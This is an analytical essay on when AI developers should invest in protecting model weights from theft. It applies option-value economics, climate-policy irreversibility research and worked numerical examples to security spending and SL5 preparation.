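A choice between two levels simplifies the arithmetic, but developers can also buy security in smaller amounts, by hiring another team or adding another check. *Information and the concept of option value* notes that some conclusions about option value change when the choice is continuous. The main result holds here because theft is still all-or-nothing. Learning lowers the later cost of a model that nobody has stolen, so it makes preventing a theft more valuable.

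Gordon and Loeb's model, the usual starting point for this kind of problem, covers a single period in which a company chooses how much to spend on protecting some information. Each additional dollar reduces the chance of a breach by less than the one before. In one of their two main classes of examples, the chance falls exponentially, so each additional dollar cuts it by the same proportion.

Let z be the spending on security, p₀ the chance of theft with no extra spending, and k the cost of cutting that chance by a factor of e, which is about 2.72. The chance of theft is then

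p = p₀·e^(−z/k)

In the second period, a developer that knows D minimises z + p·D. It should spend until one more unit of spending prevents exactly one more unit of expected harm, which happens when p = k/D. If the harm is twice as large, the best remaining chance of theft is half as large. Putting this back into the cost gives

Later cost = k + k·ln(p₀·D/k)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. A developer that learns nothing uses E[D] in place of D. One that learns D has a different cost for each possible value, so its expected cost contains the average of the logarithms. Everything else cancels when one cost is subtracted from the other:

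QOV = k·(ln E[D] − E[ln D])

This can't be negative, again because of Jensen's inequality. The formula holds as long as even an ordinary model is worth some protection, meaning p₀·D is greater than k for every possible D.

The part in brackets measures how widely the possible harms vary proportionally. In the base example, the ordinary average of D is 109, and the geometric average, which comes from averaging the logarithms, is about 15.9. The logarithm of their ratio is 1.93, so the quasi-option value is 1.93 times k.

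With p₀ at 20% and k at 1, a developer that learns nothing has a later cost of 4.08, and one that learns D has an expected later cost of 2.15. In the first period, both should spend until the remaining chance of theft is k ÷ (E[D] − W), which is 0.953% without learning and 0.936% with it. Learning therefore lowers the best remaining chance of theft by about 1.8% in relative terms and raises early spending from 3.04 to 3.06.

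The effect is smaller than in the base example mainly because security is cheaper here. The base example's high security cuts the chance of theft tenfold for 15, which corresponds to a k of about 6.5. At that price an ordinary model isn't worth protecting at all, so the short formula doesn't apply, but the costs can be worked out directly. The chance of theft remaining at the best security level falls from 6.9% to 6.2%, or by about 9%.

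Both developers' spending is consistent with Gordon and Loeb's best-known result, that a company should never spend more than about 37% of the loss it would expect without extra security. In the smooth example with k at 1, the expected loss in the first period is 21.8, and the developer spends about 14% of it. *Investing in Cybersecurity* cites mathematicians who extended the 37% limit to many other breach functions, and other researchers who found cases where it fails.

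Gordon and Loeb also excluded catastrophic losses from their model, because they thought it unrealistic to assume risk neutrality about them. A risk-averse society would pay more to prevent a catastrophic theft than these calculations suggest, with or without the prospect of learning.

### Spread and size

The formula separates the size of a danger from the uncertainty about it, which people often combine when they call a danger "huge and uncertain". If every possible harm is multiplied by 100, so that a dangerous model does 100,000 units of harm and an ordinary one does 1,000, the ratio between the two averages stays the same, and so does the quasi-option value. The best remaining chance of theft falls about a hundredfold, to 0.009%, but almost all of that fall comes from the larger expected harm, and the prospect of learning lowers the chance by only 0.02%.

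Spreading the harms further apart does increase the quasi-option value. If the possible harms follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the part in brackets equals half the variance of ln D. Assuming again that nearly every possible theft is worth some protection, the quasi-option value is about 2.7 times k when one standard deviation is a factor of 10, and about 10.6 times k when it is a factor of 100. Doubling the standard deviation in orders of magnitude therefore quadruples the value of the prospect of learning. A developer that isn't sure whether its model would cause a hundred units of harm or two hundred has little to gain from finding out.

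This clean separation depends on the exponential form. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models a firm that decides how much AI to deploy and how much to spend defending it. In that model, the chance of a breach falls more slowly with spending than under the exponential form, and the best level of spending grows roughly with the square root of the possible loss instead of its logarithm. One of Gordon and Loeb's examples has the same property.

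When the probability of theft falls as 0.2 ÷ (1 + z), the quasi-option value for the base example's harms is 3.96. The prospect of learning lowers the chance of theft at the best security level from 4.46% to 4.37%, a relative drop of 1.9%, which is almost the same as before. But multiplying every harm by 100 now multiplies the quasi-option value by 10. Larger harms make learning more valuable in this version because protecting against them is expensive, and the developer would like to know whether it needs that protection. The expected harm still grows ten times as much as the quasi-option value, so learning's share of the case for early security shrinks to about 0.2%.

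The prospect of learning therefore raises the best security level most when the possible harms differ by orders of magnitude, the developer would respond very differently to different results, and strong security is expensive compared with the expected harm. If the expected harm is enormous, the developer should already be close to the best protection it can get, so the prospect of learning can raise the level only slightly.

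### When security takes time to raise

The analysis so far assumes that the developer can switch to high security as soon as the results arrive. In practice, moving up a level can take years. According to the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of requirements drawn up with AI companies and government partners, developers must start on some measures now to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also expects that securing hardware supply chains and facilities would take years.

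One group is trying to make the model's assumption more realistic. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the group wants American AI companies to be able to activate SL5 within three to six months of choosing to do so. Activation would still take much longer than the few weeks OpenAI needed to settle its question about Astra.

Suppose we change the base example so that high security is available in the second period only to a developer that prepared for it in the first. A developer that didn't prepare has to stay with low security and has a later cost of 21.8, whatever the tests show. One that did prepare has a later cost of 17.18 without learning and 5.30 with it, as before.

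Suppose also that preparing doesn't make the weights any safer in the first period, when the developer still has low security and an 80% chance of avoiding a theft. Preparation is then worth 0.8 × (21.8 − 17.18), or 3.7, if the developer will learn nothing, and 0.8 × (21.8 − 5.30), or 13.2, if it will learn the truth. The prospect of learning makes preparation more than three times as valuable, whereas it made early protection only 13% more valuable.

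The difference comes from how often each kind of spending makes it possible to respond. Early protection does so only in the 18% of cases where it stops a theft that would otherwise have happened. Preparation does so in all of the 80% of cases where the weights are still safe, because no response is possible without it.

When a developer can prepare only by building the high security and using it from the start, the most it is worth paying early rises 58%, from 20.2 without learning to 31.9 with it. This exceeds the 25% ceiling because the early spending both keeps future choices open and reduces the chance of theft.

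In this calculation, the prospect of test results is a fairly weak reason to run every new AI model under the tightest security, and a much stronger reason to be able to tighten security when the results arrive. A developer could prepare to do so by designing an isolated data centre and ordering parts with long delivery times, while its researchers keep working under the current rules. But much of the money spent on these preparations would be lost if the AI model turned out to be ordinary, and in the calculation the choice of whether to spend it depends only on price.

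## What if the security spending cannot be undone either?

A developer that builds an isolated data centre and then finds that its model is ordinary can't get most of the money back. Building the data centre is therefore irreversible too, and by Arrow, Fisher and Henry's reasoning, a developer that expects test results should be slower to build it. This objection is hard to dismiss because the precautionary claim relies on the same theorem.

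The base example avoided this problem because the developer could pay for high security one period at a time and stop whenever it liked. Since the 1990s, economists who study climate policy have worked on the harder case, in which protective spending cannot be undone either. Economists who study computer security have worked on their own version of it.

### Two kinds of permanence in climate policy

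Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries, which is a reason to cut emissions before knowing how bad the damage will be. But money spent on equipment to cut emissions can't be recovered, and that is a reason to wait. Pindyck (2020), in *What We Know and Don't Know about Climate Change*, concludes that both effects are present and their net effect is ambiguous.

The second effect can be large. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, models a government that can pay a sunk cost once to end emissions permanently, while the social cost of pollution drifts up and down at random. Without uncertainty, the government should act when the benefit equals the cost. With uncertainty, it should wait until the benefit is γ/(γ − 1) times the cost, where γ (gamma) depends on the discount rate and on how much the social cost fluctuates. At a discount rate of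 4%, with no trend and fluctuations of 20% a year, γ is 2, so the benefit must be twice the cost. The factor doesn't depend on how long the pollutant lasts, so in this version of the model, permanence increases the benefit of acting but gives no further reason to act early.

In *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, Kolstad (1996) studied the two effects together. Society might emit too much before it learns that the damage is severe, or it might invest in pollution controls that turn out to be unnecessary. Pindyck describes an earlier model of Kolstad's in which society can cut emissions in either of two periods and learns more about the benefits in between. If the cuts involve no sunk cost, faster learning calls for lower emissions at the start, as Arrow, Fisher and Henry would predict. If the cost is even partly sunk, faster learning can call for either lower or higher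 emissions at the start.

A second 1996 paper by Kolstad, *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation*, suggests a solution. In its simulations of the climate and the economy, a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one because it leaves policy more flexible. So the prospect of learning more may affect what kind of precaution to take, as well as how much.

In *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, Ulph and Ulph (1997) challenged the common view that the irreversibility effect calls for stronger action on climate change now. They showed that even the simplest model of global warming does not meet the standard conditions for predicting the direction of the effect. When they added uncertainty and learning to an existing model based on climate data, they found that for most parameter values a government that expects better information should cut emissions less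 today. They got this result without assuming that the cuts involve sunk investment.

The likely reason is that a government can make up for high emissions now with deeper cuts later. The carbon dioxide already in the air stays there, but the eventual total can still be close to what the government would have chosen with better information. Permanence matters only if the news is so bad that the government would want emissions below zero. A developer can't make up for a theft in the same way. So Ulph and Ulph's result is weak evidence about model weights, while Kolstad's point about sunk costs applies to them directly.

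The answer also depends on what "sunk" means. Narain and Fisher (2000), in *The Optimal Control of a Stock Pollutant with Sunk Capital*, object that Kolstad treated equipment as sunk if it lasted a long time. Durable equipment may still be easy to sell, so they call an investment sunk if the owner can't convert it to another use. Under that definition, making the equipment more sunk didn't change how much society should invest in the long run, whereas making the pollutant more permanent called for more investment. An owner who will go on needing the equipment has no reason to care about its resale value. Their model leaves out learning, so it doesn't settle the question, but the owner of a data centre that will protect one model after another likewise has no reason to care about its resale value.

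### Waiting to see who attacks

In 2003 Gordon and Loeb, with William Lucyshyn, used option theory to defend a "wait-and-see" approach to information security. A company that spends little at first can see which attacks happen and then spend on stopping those. By this argument, some companies that tighten security only after a break-in may be behaving rationally, even though they look negligent.

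Böhme and Moore (2010) modeled a similar idea as a game. A defender owns an asset worth $1 million and faces 25 possible kinds of attack, each of which it can block at a known price. The defender knows only roughly how hard each attack is to carry out, while the attacker knows exactly and uses the easiest one still open if it is profitable. Similarly, when British banks introduced PINs for card payments, fraud in shops fell, but thieves moved to foreign cash machines and to purchases made without the card.

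The table compares two defenders, one that must choose all its defences at the start and one that can add more after each round. The first column shows how uncertain they are about the difficulty of the attacks.

| Uncertainty | Early defences, single choice | Rounds with an attack | Early defences, can add later | Rounds with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
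| 4 | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

At moderate uncertainty, a defender that can respond later starts with 9 defences instead of 12. It suffers more attacks, but its return on security spending rises from 31% to 53% because it spends less on unnecessary defences. At high uncertainty the effect reverses, and the defender starts with 7 defences if it can respond later but buys none if it must decide everything at the start. Sunk costs don't always favour delay in this model either, since adding them at moderate uncertainty raises the early investment of a defender that can respond later.

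The wait-and-see strategy works in this game because each attack costs the defender only $25,000, or 2.5% of the asset's value. The defender can lose several times and use what it learns to protect the rest. A developer whose weights have been stolen can fix the vulnerability, but the fix will only protect its next model. The developer also learns from the attack where its defences were weak, not how dangerous the model is.

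Developers can still use part of the idea by hiring outsiders to attack their systems and by studying break-ins that did not reach the weights, such as Hacktron's at OpenAI. They can then learn which defences to buy first without having a model stolen.

### What a developer can get back

Unrecoverable spending does not always support the objection. In the base example, the developer never gets back the 15 it spends on early security, yet the prospect of learning still raises the most it should pay. That money buys protection only until the results arrive, which can't be bought afterwards. Waiting saves money only if the early payment also covers the time after the results, when the developer may know that it doesn't need the protection.

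So a developer has to estimate how much of each measure's cost it could avoid or recover if the model turned out to be ordinary. The estimates below are rough judgements.

| Measure | If the model proves ordinary |
|---|---|
| Caps on outgoing data | The developer can lift them the same day |
| Limits on which staff can reach the weights | It can restore access within days |
| Extra security staff | It can reassign or dismiss them |
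| Designs, permits and early orders of parts | It can keep the designs and cancel or resell some orders |
| Special hardware | It can use it for later models if it fits, or sell it at a loss |
| Isolated data centre | It can use it for later models, but can't recover most of the construction cost |
| Lost lead over competitors | It can speed up again, but rivals keep the time they gained |

Brianna Rosen says stronger security would require three changes, which differ in how easily they can be reversed. Restricting employees' access is easy to reverse. Isolating systems from outside networks can be easy to reverse if it means changing some settings, but nearly impossible if it means building a separate site. Tighter control of suppliers falls in between, since a developer can drop an inspection but may have signed long contracts with the suppliers that passed it. According to Mehta, Rosen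 also wants the US government to share classified threat assessments with the companies. That would help them judge how likely a theft is, and they could act on it without building anything.

Any of Rosen's three changes could slow the company's research, and it can't recover the lost time. A developer should therefore count a lost lead, including any losses that follow in later years, as a drawback of any measure that causes it. But waiting for the results doesn't reduce the drawbacks of protecting the weights before the results arrive, so a lost lead gives no further reason to delay that protection.

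The largest projects may be very expensive. Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on security at Anthropic and now runs the non-profit Palisade Research, guessed in a February 2024 talk (*AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*) that reaching SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's total budget. He also said that RAND's work suggested it might need up to five years of research and development. He stressed that he was unsure of the cost, and the figures are now almost three years old. If they are even roughly right, a company that built such defences for a model that didn't need them would have made a very large mistake.

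### A facility that costs 25

A change to the base example illustrates the objection. Suppose the developer can't pay for high security period by period, but can build a facility for 25, either now or after the test results. Once built, the facility provides high security for as long as the model exists, and it has no resale value. As before, the chance of a theft in each period is 20% with low security and 2% with high security, and the expected harm from a theft is 109.

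If the developer builds now, it pays 25 and expects 2.2 of harm in the first period. There is a 98% chance that nobody steals the model, in which case the developer expects another 2.2 in the second. The total is 29.3, and learning doesn't change it, because the developer has already paid for the facility and will use it whatever the tests show.

If the developer waits, it expects 21.8 of harm in the first period. What happens next depends on learning.

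- **No learning.** Building in the second period would cost 27.2, including the remaining risk, while low security costs 21.8. The developer therefore never builds. There is an 80% chance that it still has a model to protect, so its total is 21.8 + 0.8 × 21.8, or 39.2.
- **Learning.** The developer builds only if the model is dangerous, at a cost of 45 including the remaining risk. If the model is ordinary, it stays with low security at a cost of 2. The average is 6.3, and the total is 21.8 + 0.8 × 6.3, or 26.8.

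So a developer that will learn nothing should build at once, and one that expects test results should wait. The prospect of learning has reduced early security here, contrary to the precautionary claim. It also lowers the most the developer should be willing to pay for a facility at the start, from 34.9 to 22.3.

The theorem still holds, but there are now two options to preserve. A theft removes the option to protect the model later, and building removes the option to save the 25. In this example, the test results add more value to the option to save the 25, because nine models in ten turn out to be ordinary.

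The effect depends as much on the form of the security as on its level. Suppose the developer could choose between the facility and the original arrangement of 15 per period. Without learning, it should build the facility, since paying by the period would cost 34.0 in total. With learning, it should pay for high security in the first period and then decide whether to continue, for a total of 22.4. Both developers would guard the model heavily from the start, but the one that expects to learn would choose the arrangement it can cancel. Kolstad's temporary carbon tax has the same advantage. A developer might get similar flexibility by leasing space in a secure site that somebody else has built, if one exists.

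### How easily the answer changes

The case for waiting assumes that the developer can finish the facility soon after the tests show that it needs one. If it can't, the results don't help, and waiting again costs 39.2, compared with 29.3 for building now. Waiting is better only if the developer is at least 80% sure that the facility will be ready in time.

When SL5 measures take years, few developers could be that confident. A developer could instead stop using a dangerous model and keep it in safe storage while it builds the facility. In the example, waiting would still be better if the pause cost less than about 31 units, which is a little more than the price of the facility. The answer therefore depends heavily on how much the company would lose by not using the model. For a company's best model, a pause of several years would probably cost far more than the facility.

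The result is also sensitive to the harm and to the chance that the model is dangerous. The developer should build now, even though it expects to learn, if stealing a dangerous model would do more than about 1,140 units of harm instead of 1,000, or if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 11.3% instead of 10%. A developer that expects to learn nothing should build if that chance is above 6.9%. So the prospect of learning reverses the decision only for developers who estimate the chance at between about 7% and 11%.

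Building now would be the better plan if the developer could resell the facility for even 18% of its price, or about 4.6 units, after finding that the model was ordinary. In the example, then, sunk cost is a good reason to delay only if nearly all the cost is sunk, the stakes are moderate and construction is quick.

### What to buy first

These results suggest that a developer should take reversible measures early, since it can drop them if the news is good. It should also pay early for slow preparations if stronger security would arrive too late without them. It should delay spending it cannot recover if it could still make that spending in time.

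In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, Tewari (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about companies adopting AI. A company can install a full system now, run a small pilot, or wait for the technology to improve. A pilot is better than waiting only if the skills it builds are worth more than it costs, so uncertainty alone doesn't justify one. Early preparations for a secure facility are like the pilot, and they waste money unless they make a later move to high security possible.

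To test the rule in the example, suppose the facility will be ready in time only if the developer spends an extra 2 on preparation before the results arrive. Suppose also that caps on outgoing data cost 3 per period and cut the chance of a theft from 20% to 10%. In every case, the developer learns what the model can do.

| Plan | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Low security throughout | 39.2 |
| Build the facility now | 29.3 |
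| Prepare now, build if the model is dangerous | 28.8 |
| Caps now, keep them if the model is dangerous | 24.8 |
| Caps and preparation now, build if the model is dangerous | 21.6 |

The last plan follows the rule and is the cheapest. Caps are much weaker than the facility, but they help because they reduce the main drawback of waiting, the risk of a theft before the results. They would be worth their price even if they lowered that risk by only three percentage points. For a developer that already has caps, preparation is worth up to 5.2 units, about a fifth of the price of the facility.

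The rule does worse when the facility can protect more than one model. Suppose the developer will train a second model with the same chance of being dangerous, and the facility will suit both. Building at the start then costs 33.6 for the two models together, while following the rule costs 39.8, even if the developer has to prepare only once. The developer still can't recover the money, but is much less likely to regret spending it. Narain and Fisher make this point about equipment that its owner will go on needing.

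Frontier developers train new models every few months, so they should probably defer security spending only if it would be useful for just one model. Whether a facility is worth building early depends on how long it will stay useful. Tewari finds that a company has more reason to install a system early if it can upgrade the system cheaply as the technology improves. A data centre that can take new chips without a redesign would be a better early purchase than one designed around today's hardware.

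The rule also requires the developer to build the facility when the tests show that it should. A company might not do so if other people would bear most of the harm. Böhme and Moore warn that their model counts only the defender's own losses, and that the public may need more early protection than the defender would choose. If the company in the example counted only a tenth of the harm, it would expect a loss of 27 from building the facility and 20 from staying at low security, so it would stay at low security even after learning that the model was dangerous. Mehta reports that Anne Neuberger thinks the labs should be required to do much more. Requiring a company to build after a bad result would make it safer to let the company wait, provided it had prepared well enough to build in time.

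## What have later theory and calculation found about the direction and size of the effect?

In the examples so far, the prospect of test results justified spending more on security that the developer could stop buying later, and less on a data centre that it could not resell. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, gives a general criterion that accounts for both cases. Economists have since argued about how often learning weakens the case for caution, and a few have calculated how large the effect is in practice, mostly for climate policy.

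### Epstein's test

In Epstein's model, a person makes a first choice x₁, receives a signal about something unknown, and then makes a second choice. Epstein compares two people who start with the same beliefs and differ only in how informative their signals will be. One signal is more informative than another if anyone, facing any decision, would do at least as well with it as with the other.

Let b be a person's beliefs after the signal, meaning the probability they give to each possible state of the world. J(x₁, b) is the best result they can then expect. The test uses the slope of J with respect to x₁, which is how much a small increase in x₁ would later be worth to someone with beliefs b.

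- If the slope is convex in b, better information raises the best x₁.
- If the slope is concave in b, better information lowers it.
- If the slope is neither, better information can raise or lower it, depending on the signal.

A convex function curves upwards, so its average over two points is at least as high as its value halfway between them. A more informative signal spreads beliefs out. For example, a developer that thinks there is a 10% chance its model is dangerous will end up close to 0% or 100% if the tests are good, but will stay near 10% if they are poor. This spread raises the average of a convex function, so x₁ becomes more valuable on average and it makes sense to choose more of it.

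In Epstein's example, a planner decides how much farmland to leave unpaved. An extra unpaved hectare is valuable if the planner later wants farmland, and if they want roads instead, they can still pave it and lose nothing by having waited. The hectare's later value is therefore either zero or its expected advantage over a road, whichever is larger. This value is a convex function of the planner's beliefs, so a planner who expects better information should leave more land unpaved.

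The example also shows that information matters to today's choice only if it separates cases where the planner would pave more land from cases where it would want more farmland than it has left. If two reports would both lead the planner to pave more, being able to tell them apart makes no difference to today's choice.

In another of Epstein's examples, a manufacturer can order machines now, or later at a higher price, and can't cancel an order. A machine ordered early is later worth the smaller of what it will earn and the price of ordering it then. This value is concave, so a manufacturer that expects better information should order fewer machines now. An isolated data centre with no resale value is such a purchase.

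### The test applied to stolen weights

Let s be the chance that nobody steals the weights before the test results arrive, so that more early security means a higher s. Let μ be the developer's estimate, after the tests, of the chance that the model is dangerous. D(μ) is the expected harm from a theft, and W(μ) is the lowest expected later cost of a model that nobody has stolen. The test then takes three lines:

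1. J(s, μ) = −(1 − s)·D(μ) − s·W(μ)
2. The slope of J with respect to s is D(μ) − W(μ).
3. D(μ) is a straight line, and W(μ) is concave because it is the lowest of several straight lines, one for each security level. A straight line minus a concave function is convex.

Better information therefore raises the best s. In the base example, the later cost is 2 + 198μ with low security and 15.2 + 19.8μ with high security. W(μ) is the lower of these two costs, which is the low-security cost up to μ = 7.4% and the high-security cost above that. The slope D(μ) − W(μ) is 91.8 for a developer whose μ stays at 10%. For a developer that learns the truth, the slope is 965 with probability 10% and 8 with probability 90%, which averages 103.7. The difference of 11.9 is the quasi-option value.

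The argument holds for any number of security levels and for tests that are sometimes wrong. But it assumes that early security changes only the chance of a theft. If early security also affects what the developer pays later, the slope has a different shape.

| Early measure | Shape of its later value | With better information, buy |
|---|---|---|
| Protection that the developer can drop after the results | Convex | More |
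| Preparation without which later security would be impossible | Convex | More |
| Facility with no resale value that could also be built in time after the results | Concave | Less |
| The same facility, but with some resale value | Neither, in general | More or less |

The third row shows the facility that cost 25, where learning lowered only the cost of waiting. In the last row, learning helps after either choice, because a developer with a facility can decide whether to sell it. The test then gives no general result, much as Kolstad found for climate policy when costs are partly sunk.

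### Does risk aversion reverse the result?

The 1974 results hold without any assumption about risk aversion, but the direction of the effect can depend on risk aversion when the early choice directly affects later welfare. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) study a society that consumes something that may prove toxic. Scientists learn more about the toxicity between the first and second periods. The damage comes in the second period and is proportional to the total consumed, including most of what people consumed in the first.

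Better science has two opposing effects on early consumption. It lets society do better later on average, so people have less reason to save now. But people will also adjust to what the science finds, consuming a lot if the news is good and very little if it is bad, which makes their future welfare more variable. People who are *prudent*, in the economist's sense, save more when their future is riskier, so the added variability gives them a reason to consume less now.

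The direction of the effect depends on the utility function for consumption, v. Gollier and colleagues measure risk aversion by A = −v″/v′ and prudence by P = −v‴/v″. Better information calls for more precaution only if P is greater than 2A. Many economists use utility functions with constant relative risk aversion γ, for which A = γ/w and P = (γ + 1)/w at wealth w, so P is greater than 2A only if γ is below one. When γ is one, utility is logarithmic and better information has no effect unless society also faces a limit on what it can undo.

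This condition is awkward for supporters of the precautionary principle. Gollier and colleagues cite estimates of γ from 0.1 to 100, and say that γ would have to be about 30 to explain the high historical returns on shares. If society is that risk-averse, better science should lead it to consume more of the suspect substance today.

Their numerical example makes it possible to separate the effects of learning and permanence. Each unit of accumulated consumption does either 0.8 or 1.15 units of damage, with equal probability. The most informative signal they consider changes the probability of the higher figure to 30% or 70%. Permanence means society can't remove what it has already released by consuming a negative amount in the second period. The table shows the best first-period consumption, found by solving the model with their stated values. Their text gives 4 instead of 2.3 in the first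 row, but its other two figures for that row agree with the solution.

| Relative risk aversion | No learning | Learning, reversible | Learning, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.0 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 3.1 |

Permanence makes no difference if society expects to learn nothing, because it would not want to undo its early consumption anyway. If society does expect to learn, permanence is always a reason for more caution. But when relative risk aversion is 2, the opposite effect of learning is stronger, so society should consume slightly more than if it expected to learn nothing.

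The problem is less serious for model weights. Suppose a developer has constant absolute risk aversion, so that the pain of a total loss L grows as e^(aL), where a measures its risk aversion. In the weight-theft model, this developer should take more precaution if it expects to learn more, whereas people with the same preferences should take less in the toxic-consumption model. If learning reduces the average pain of later costs by Δ, it reduces the developer's total expected pain by (1 − p)·e^(ac)·Δ, where c is the cost of early security and p is the chance of an early theft. High security has a larger c and a smaller p, so learning makes it more attractive compared with low security.

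Society can partly make up for early consumption by consuming less later, so its early choice affects how much risk it will want to take. Because theft of model weights is all-or-nothing, a developer whose weights have been stolen has no comparable choice left.

### How often does learning weaken caution?

Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that the irreversibility effect holds much more widely than Epstein's examples suggest. They point out that his condition is sufficient but not necessary. If the slope is neither convex nor concave, the effect may still hold for the signal a decision-maker actually expects. They say the condition that Gollier and colleagues called necessary is also sufficient but not necessary.

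Part of this disagreement is about what "necessary" means. Gollier and colleagues wanted a condition that guarantees more caution for every possible improvement in information. When it fails, some improvement will lead to less caution, but that may not be the one scientists are about to make, so both papers can be right. A government can then work out whether to be more cautious if it knows roughly what it will learn, but otherwise it has no guarantee that the prospect of learning justifies more caution.

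Narain and colleagues also dispute which choice is the flexible one. Epstein describes a firm that buys machines now and hires workers later, after learning more about the price of its product. Better information can lead the firm to buy either more or fewer machines. Epstein's readers took this as a failure of the effect. Narain and colleagues measure flexibility by the range of output the firm can still produce. Having few machines gives the widest range if workers can easily replace machines; otherwise, having many machines does. In both cases, better information moves the firm towards the more flexible choice.

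This saves the principle but makes it harder to use, because a decision-maker has to work out what flexibility means before applying the principle. For example, an AI developer can't tell from "keep your options open" whether to build a secure facility.

They accept two real exceptions. One involves a benefit function with an unusual shape, which they think is rare in economic problems. The other is Epstein's saver, who puts money aside now and later learns what return it can earn. A saver who expects better information should save more if relative risk aversion is below one, to have more to invest if the return is high. If it is above one, the saver should save less, because better decisions later will leave more to live on.

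In the usual models, a single number sets both risk aversion and the desire for steady consumption over time. Narain and colleagues varied the two separately in simulations and found that better information reduced saving only when the saver strongly wanted steady consumption, whether or not the saver was very risk-averse. They consider this a special case because standard appraisals simply add up discounted benefits over time.

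That is a fair description of how an agency appraises a dam, or how a developer might appraise its security budget. It is less convincing for climate policy because many climate models, as Gollier and colleagues note, use logarithmic utility, which is exactly on the boundary. For model weights, if learning weakens caution, the reason is more likely to be sunk cost than a desire for steady consumption.

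### The climate calculations

A high estimated value of information does not by itself show that governments should act earlier. In *What is the Value of Scientific Knowledge?*, Nordhaus and Popp (1996) used a probabilistic model of the economy and climate to estimate that resolving uncertainty about global warming sooner would be worth $1.5 billion to $2 billion for each year gained. Three quarters of the value of better knowledge would come from resolving two uncertainties, the damage from climate change and the cost of cutting emissions.

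These figures help a government decide how much to spend on research, but not how far to cut emissions while it waits for the results. In the weight-theft example, too, most of the value of the tests doesn't depend on protecting the weights early.

Webster (2000), in *The Curious Role of "Learning" in Climate Policy*, asked whether expecting to learn should change early policy. Webster used a simplified version of a large climate and economic model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In the model, industrialised countries chose a limit on the growth of their emissions for 2010–2019, and then another for 2020–2100. In one version, they learned the true values of three uncertain quantities between the two choices: how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles, how quickly the oceans absorb heat and carbon, and how much economic damage warming does. In the other version,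 they learned nothing between the choices.

Learning changed the second choice in most cases. There was an 80% chance that the countries would find the danger smaller than expected and allow higher emissions after 2020, and a 14% chance that they would reduce emissions further. But the best policy for the first decade was to impose no limits, whether or not the countries expected to learn.

Webster found a difference only after setting the probabilities of all three quantities far from what experts believed. When high climate sensitivity and slow ocean uptake each had an 85% chance, instead of 20%, learning led to tighter early limits only if the chance of high economic damage was between 95% and 97.5%.

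Webster explains that learning can affect an early choice only if that choice changes the marginal costs or benefits of the later one. In the model, emissions in the first decade added to total damage but barely changed the damage an extra tonne emitted later would do. Under a simple formula fitted to the model's results, the best early emissions were proportional to 0.00738 with learning and 0.00739 without.

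Webster then added a stronger link between the periods by assuming that early limits would stimulate the invention of cheaper ways to cut emissions. The prospect of learning now changed the best early limits for a wide range of beliefs about damage, tightening them when the chance of high damage was moderate and loosening them when it was high. Webster attributes the difference to which mistake the countries would regret more, having done too little before bad news or too much before good news.

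Gollier and colleagues suggest another reason why climate models show so little effect. If utility is logarithmic and nobody expects to reach a permanent limit, learning should make no difference to early policy. Webster sums costs without using that utility function, so this can't explain Webster's result, but both explanations could apply to other models.

Model weights easily meet Webster's condition, because security in the second period is worth paying for only if nobody stole the weights in the first. Learning therefore has an effect in the base example, though a modest one.

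### Tipping points

A theft of weights looks more like a climate tipping point than gradual warming. In *Watch Your Step*, Lemoine and Traeger (2014) study a climate that can shift abruptly and irreversibly once it passes an unknown threshold. In their simulations, the possibility of tipping raises the optimal carbon tax, and does so more strongly over time. The resulting policies lower the peak temperature by up to 0.5°C.

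These figures compare a world that might pass a tipping point with one that can't, so they measure how policy should respond to the danger itself and don't isolate how much of the response comes from learning. The equivalent calculation for model weights would compare a developer whose weights might be stolen with one whose weights never could be. It would find a large effect even if neither developer ever ran a test.

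The policymaker in this model also learns differently from an AI developer. The policymaker observes how the climate responds in each period, and if warming to some level has not caused a shift, the threshold probably lies higher. For a developer, a month without a detected attack is poor evidence that its weights are safe, because a thief may have copied them unnoticed or may be about to try a new method.

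### The wild corn again

The effect of learning is easier to isolate in Fisher and Hanemann's calculation for the wild relative of corn. They assumed that a successful hybrid could lower the minimum price at which American farmers would supply corn from $1.97 a bushel to as little as $1.25. Even so, development had a much higher expected future benefit than preservation, so an agency that learned nothing would develop the land in the second period if it had not already done so.

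The permanence of development makes no difference to that agency's first decision. The agency only has to compare the first-period benefits of developing and preserving the land. The whole option value of $328 million therefore comes from learning. Under the assumed probabilities, about nine tenths of it comes from the one-in-four chance that the hybrid is worth something. Most of the rest comes from the chance that development loses money.

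Fisher and Hanemann also suggest that researchers could estimate option value by asking officials how much they would pay for information about future benefits, assuming the land had not yet been developed. Without that assumption, the answers would give the value of information in the whole decision. A similar survey could ask an AI developer's security staff what reliable test results would be worth if the weights were still safe. Their answers would reflect their own guesses about the danger, but might show whether they expected the results to change anything.

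### What carries over to weight theft

The sudden, permanent event in the tipping-point model and the all-or-nothing choice in the original dam example both apply fairly well to the theft of model weights. The gradual build-up of carbon dioxide does not, because a developer can't make up for a theft later.

The wait for information is also much shorter than in climate policy, often weeks instead of decades, so discounting hardly matters. A shorter wait reduces both the cost of protection and the chance of a theft during the wait, so it doesn't by itself make learning a larger part of the case for early security. If both fall in proportion and everything after the wait stays the same, learning raises the maximum worth paying for protection by the same percentage as it would with a longer wait.

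The largest difference from the climate case is that thieves can choose when to act. Plans to tighten climate policy don't make the climate tip earlier, but a thief who expects security to improve after the tests has a reason to attack before them. If thieves in the base example move all their second-period effort into the first, the chance of an early theft becomes 36% with low security and about 4% with high security, and there is no later risk. Early protection is then worth up to about 35 units instead of 18.7, but none of that value comes from learning, because the developer has nothing left to decide once the results arrive.

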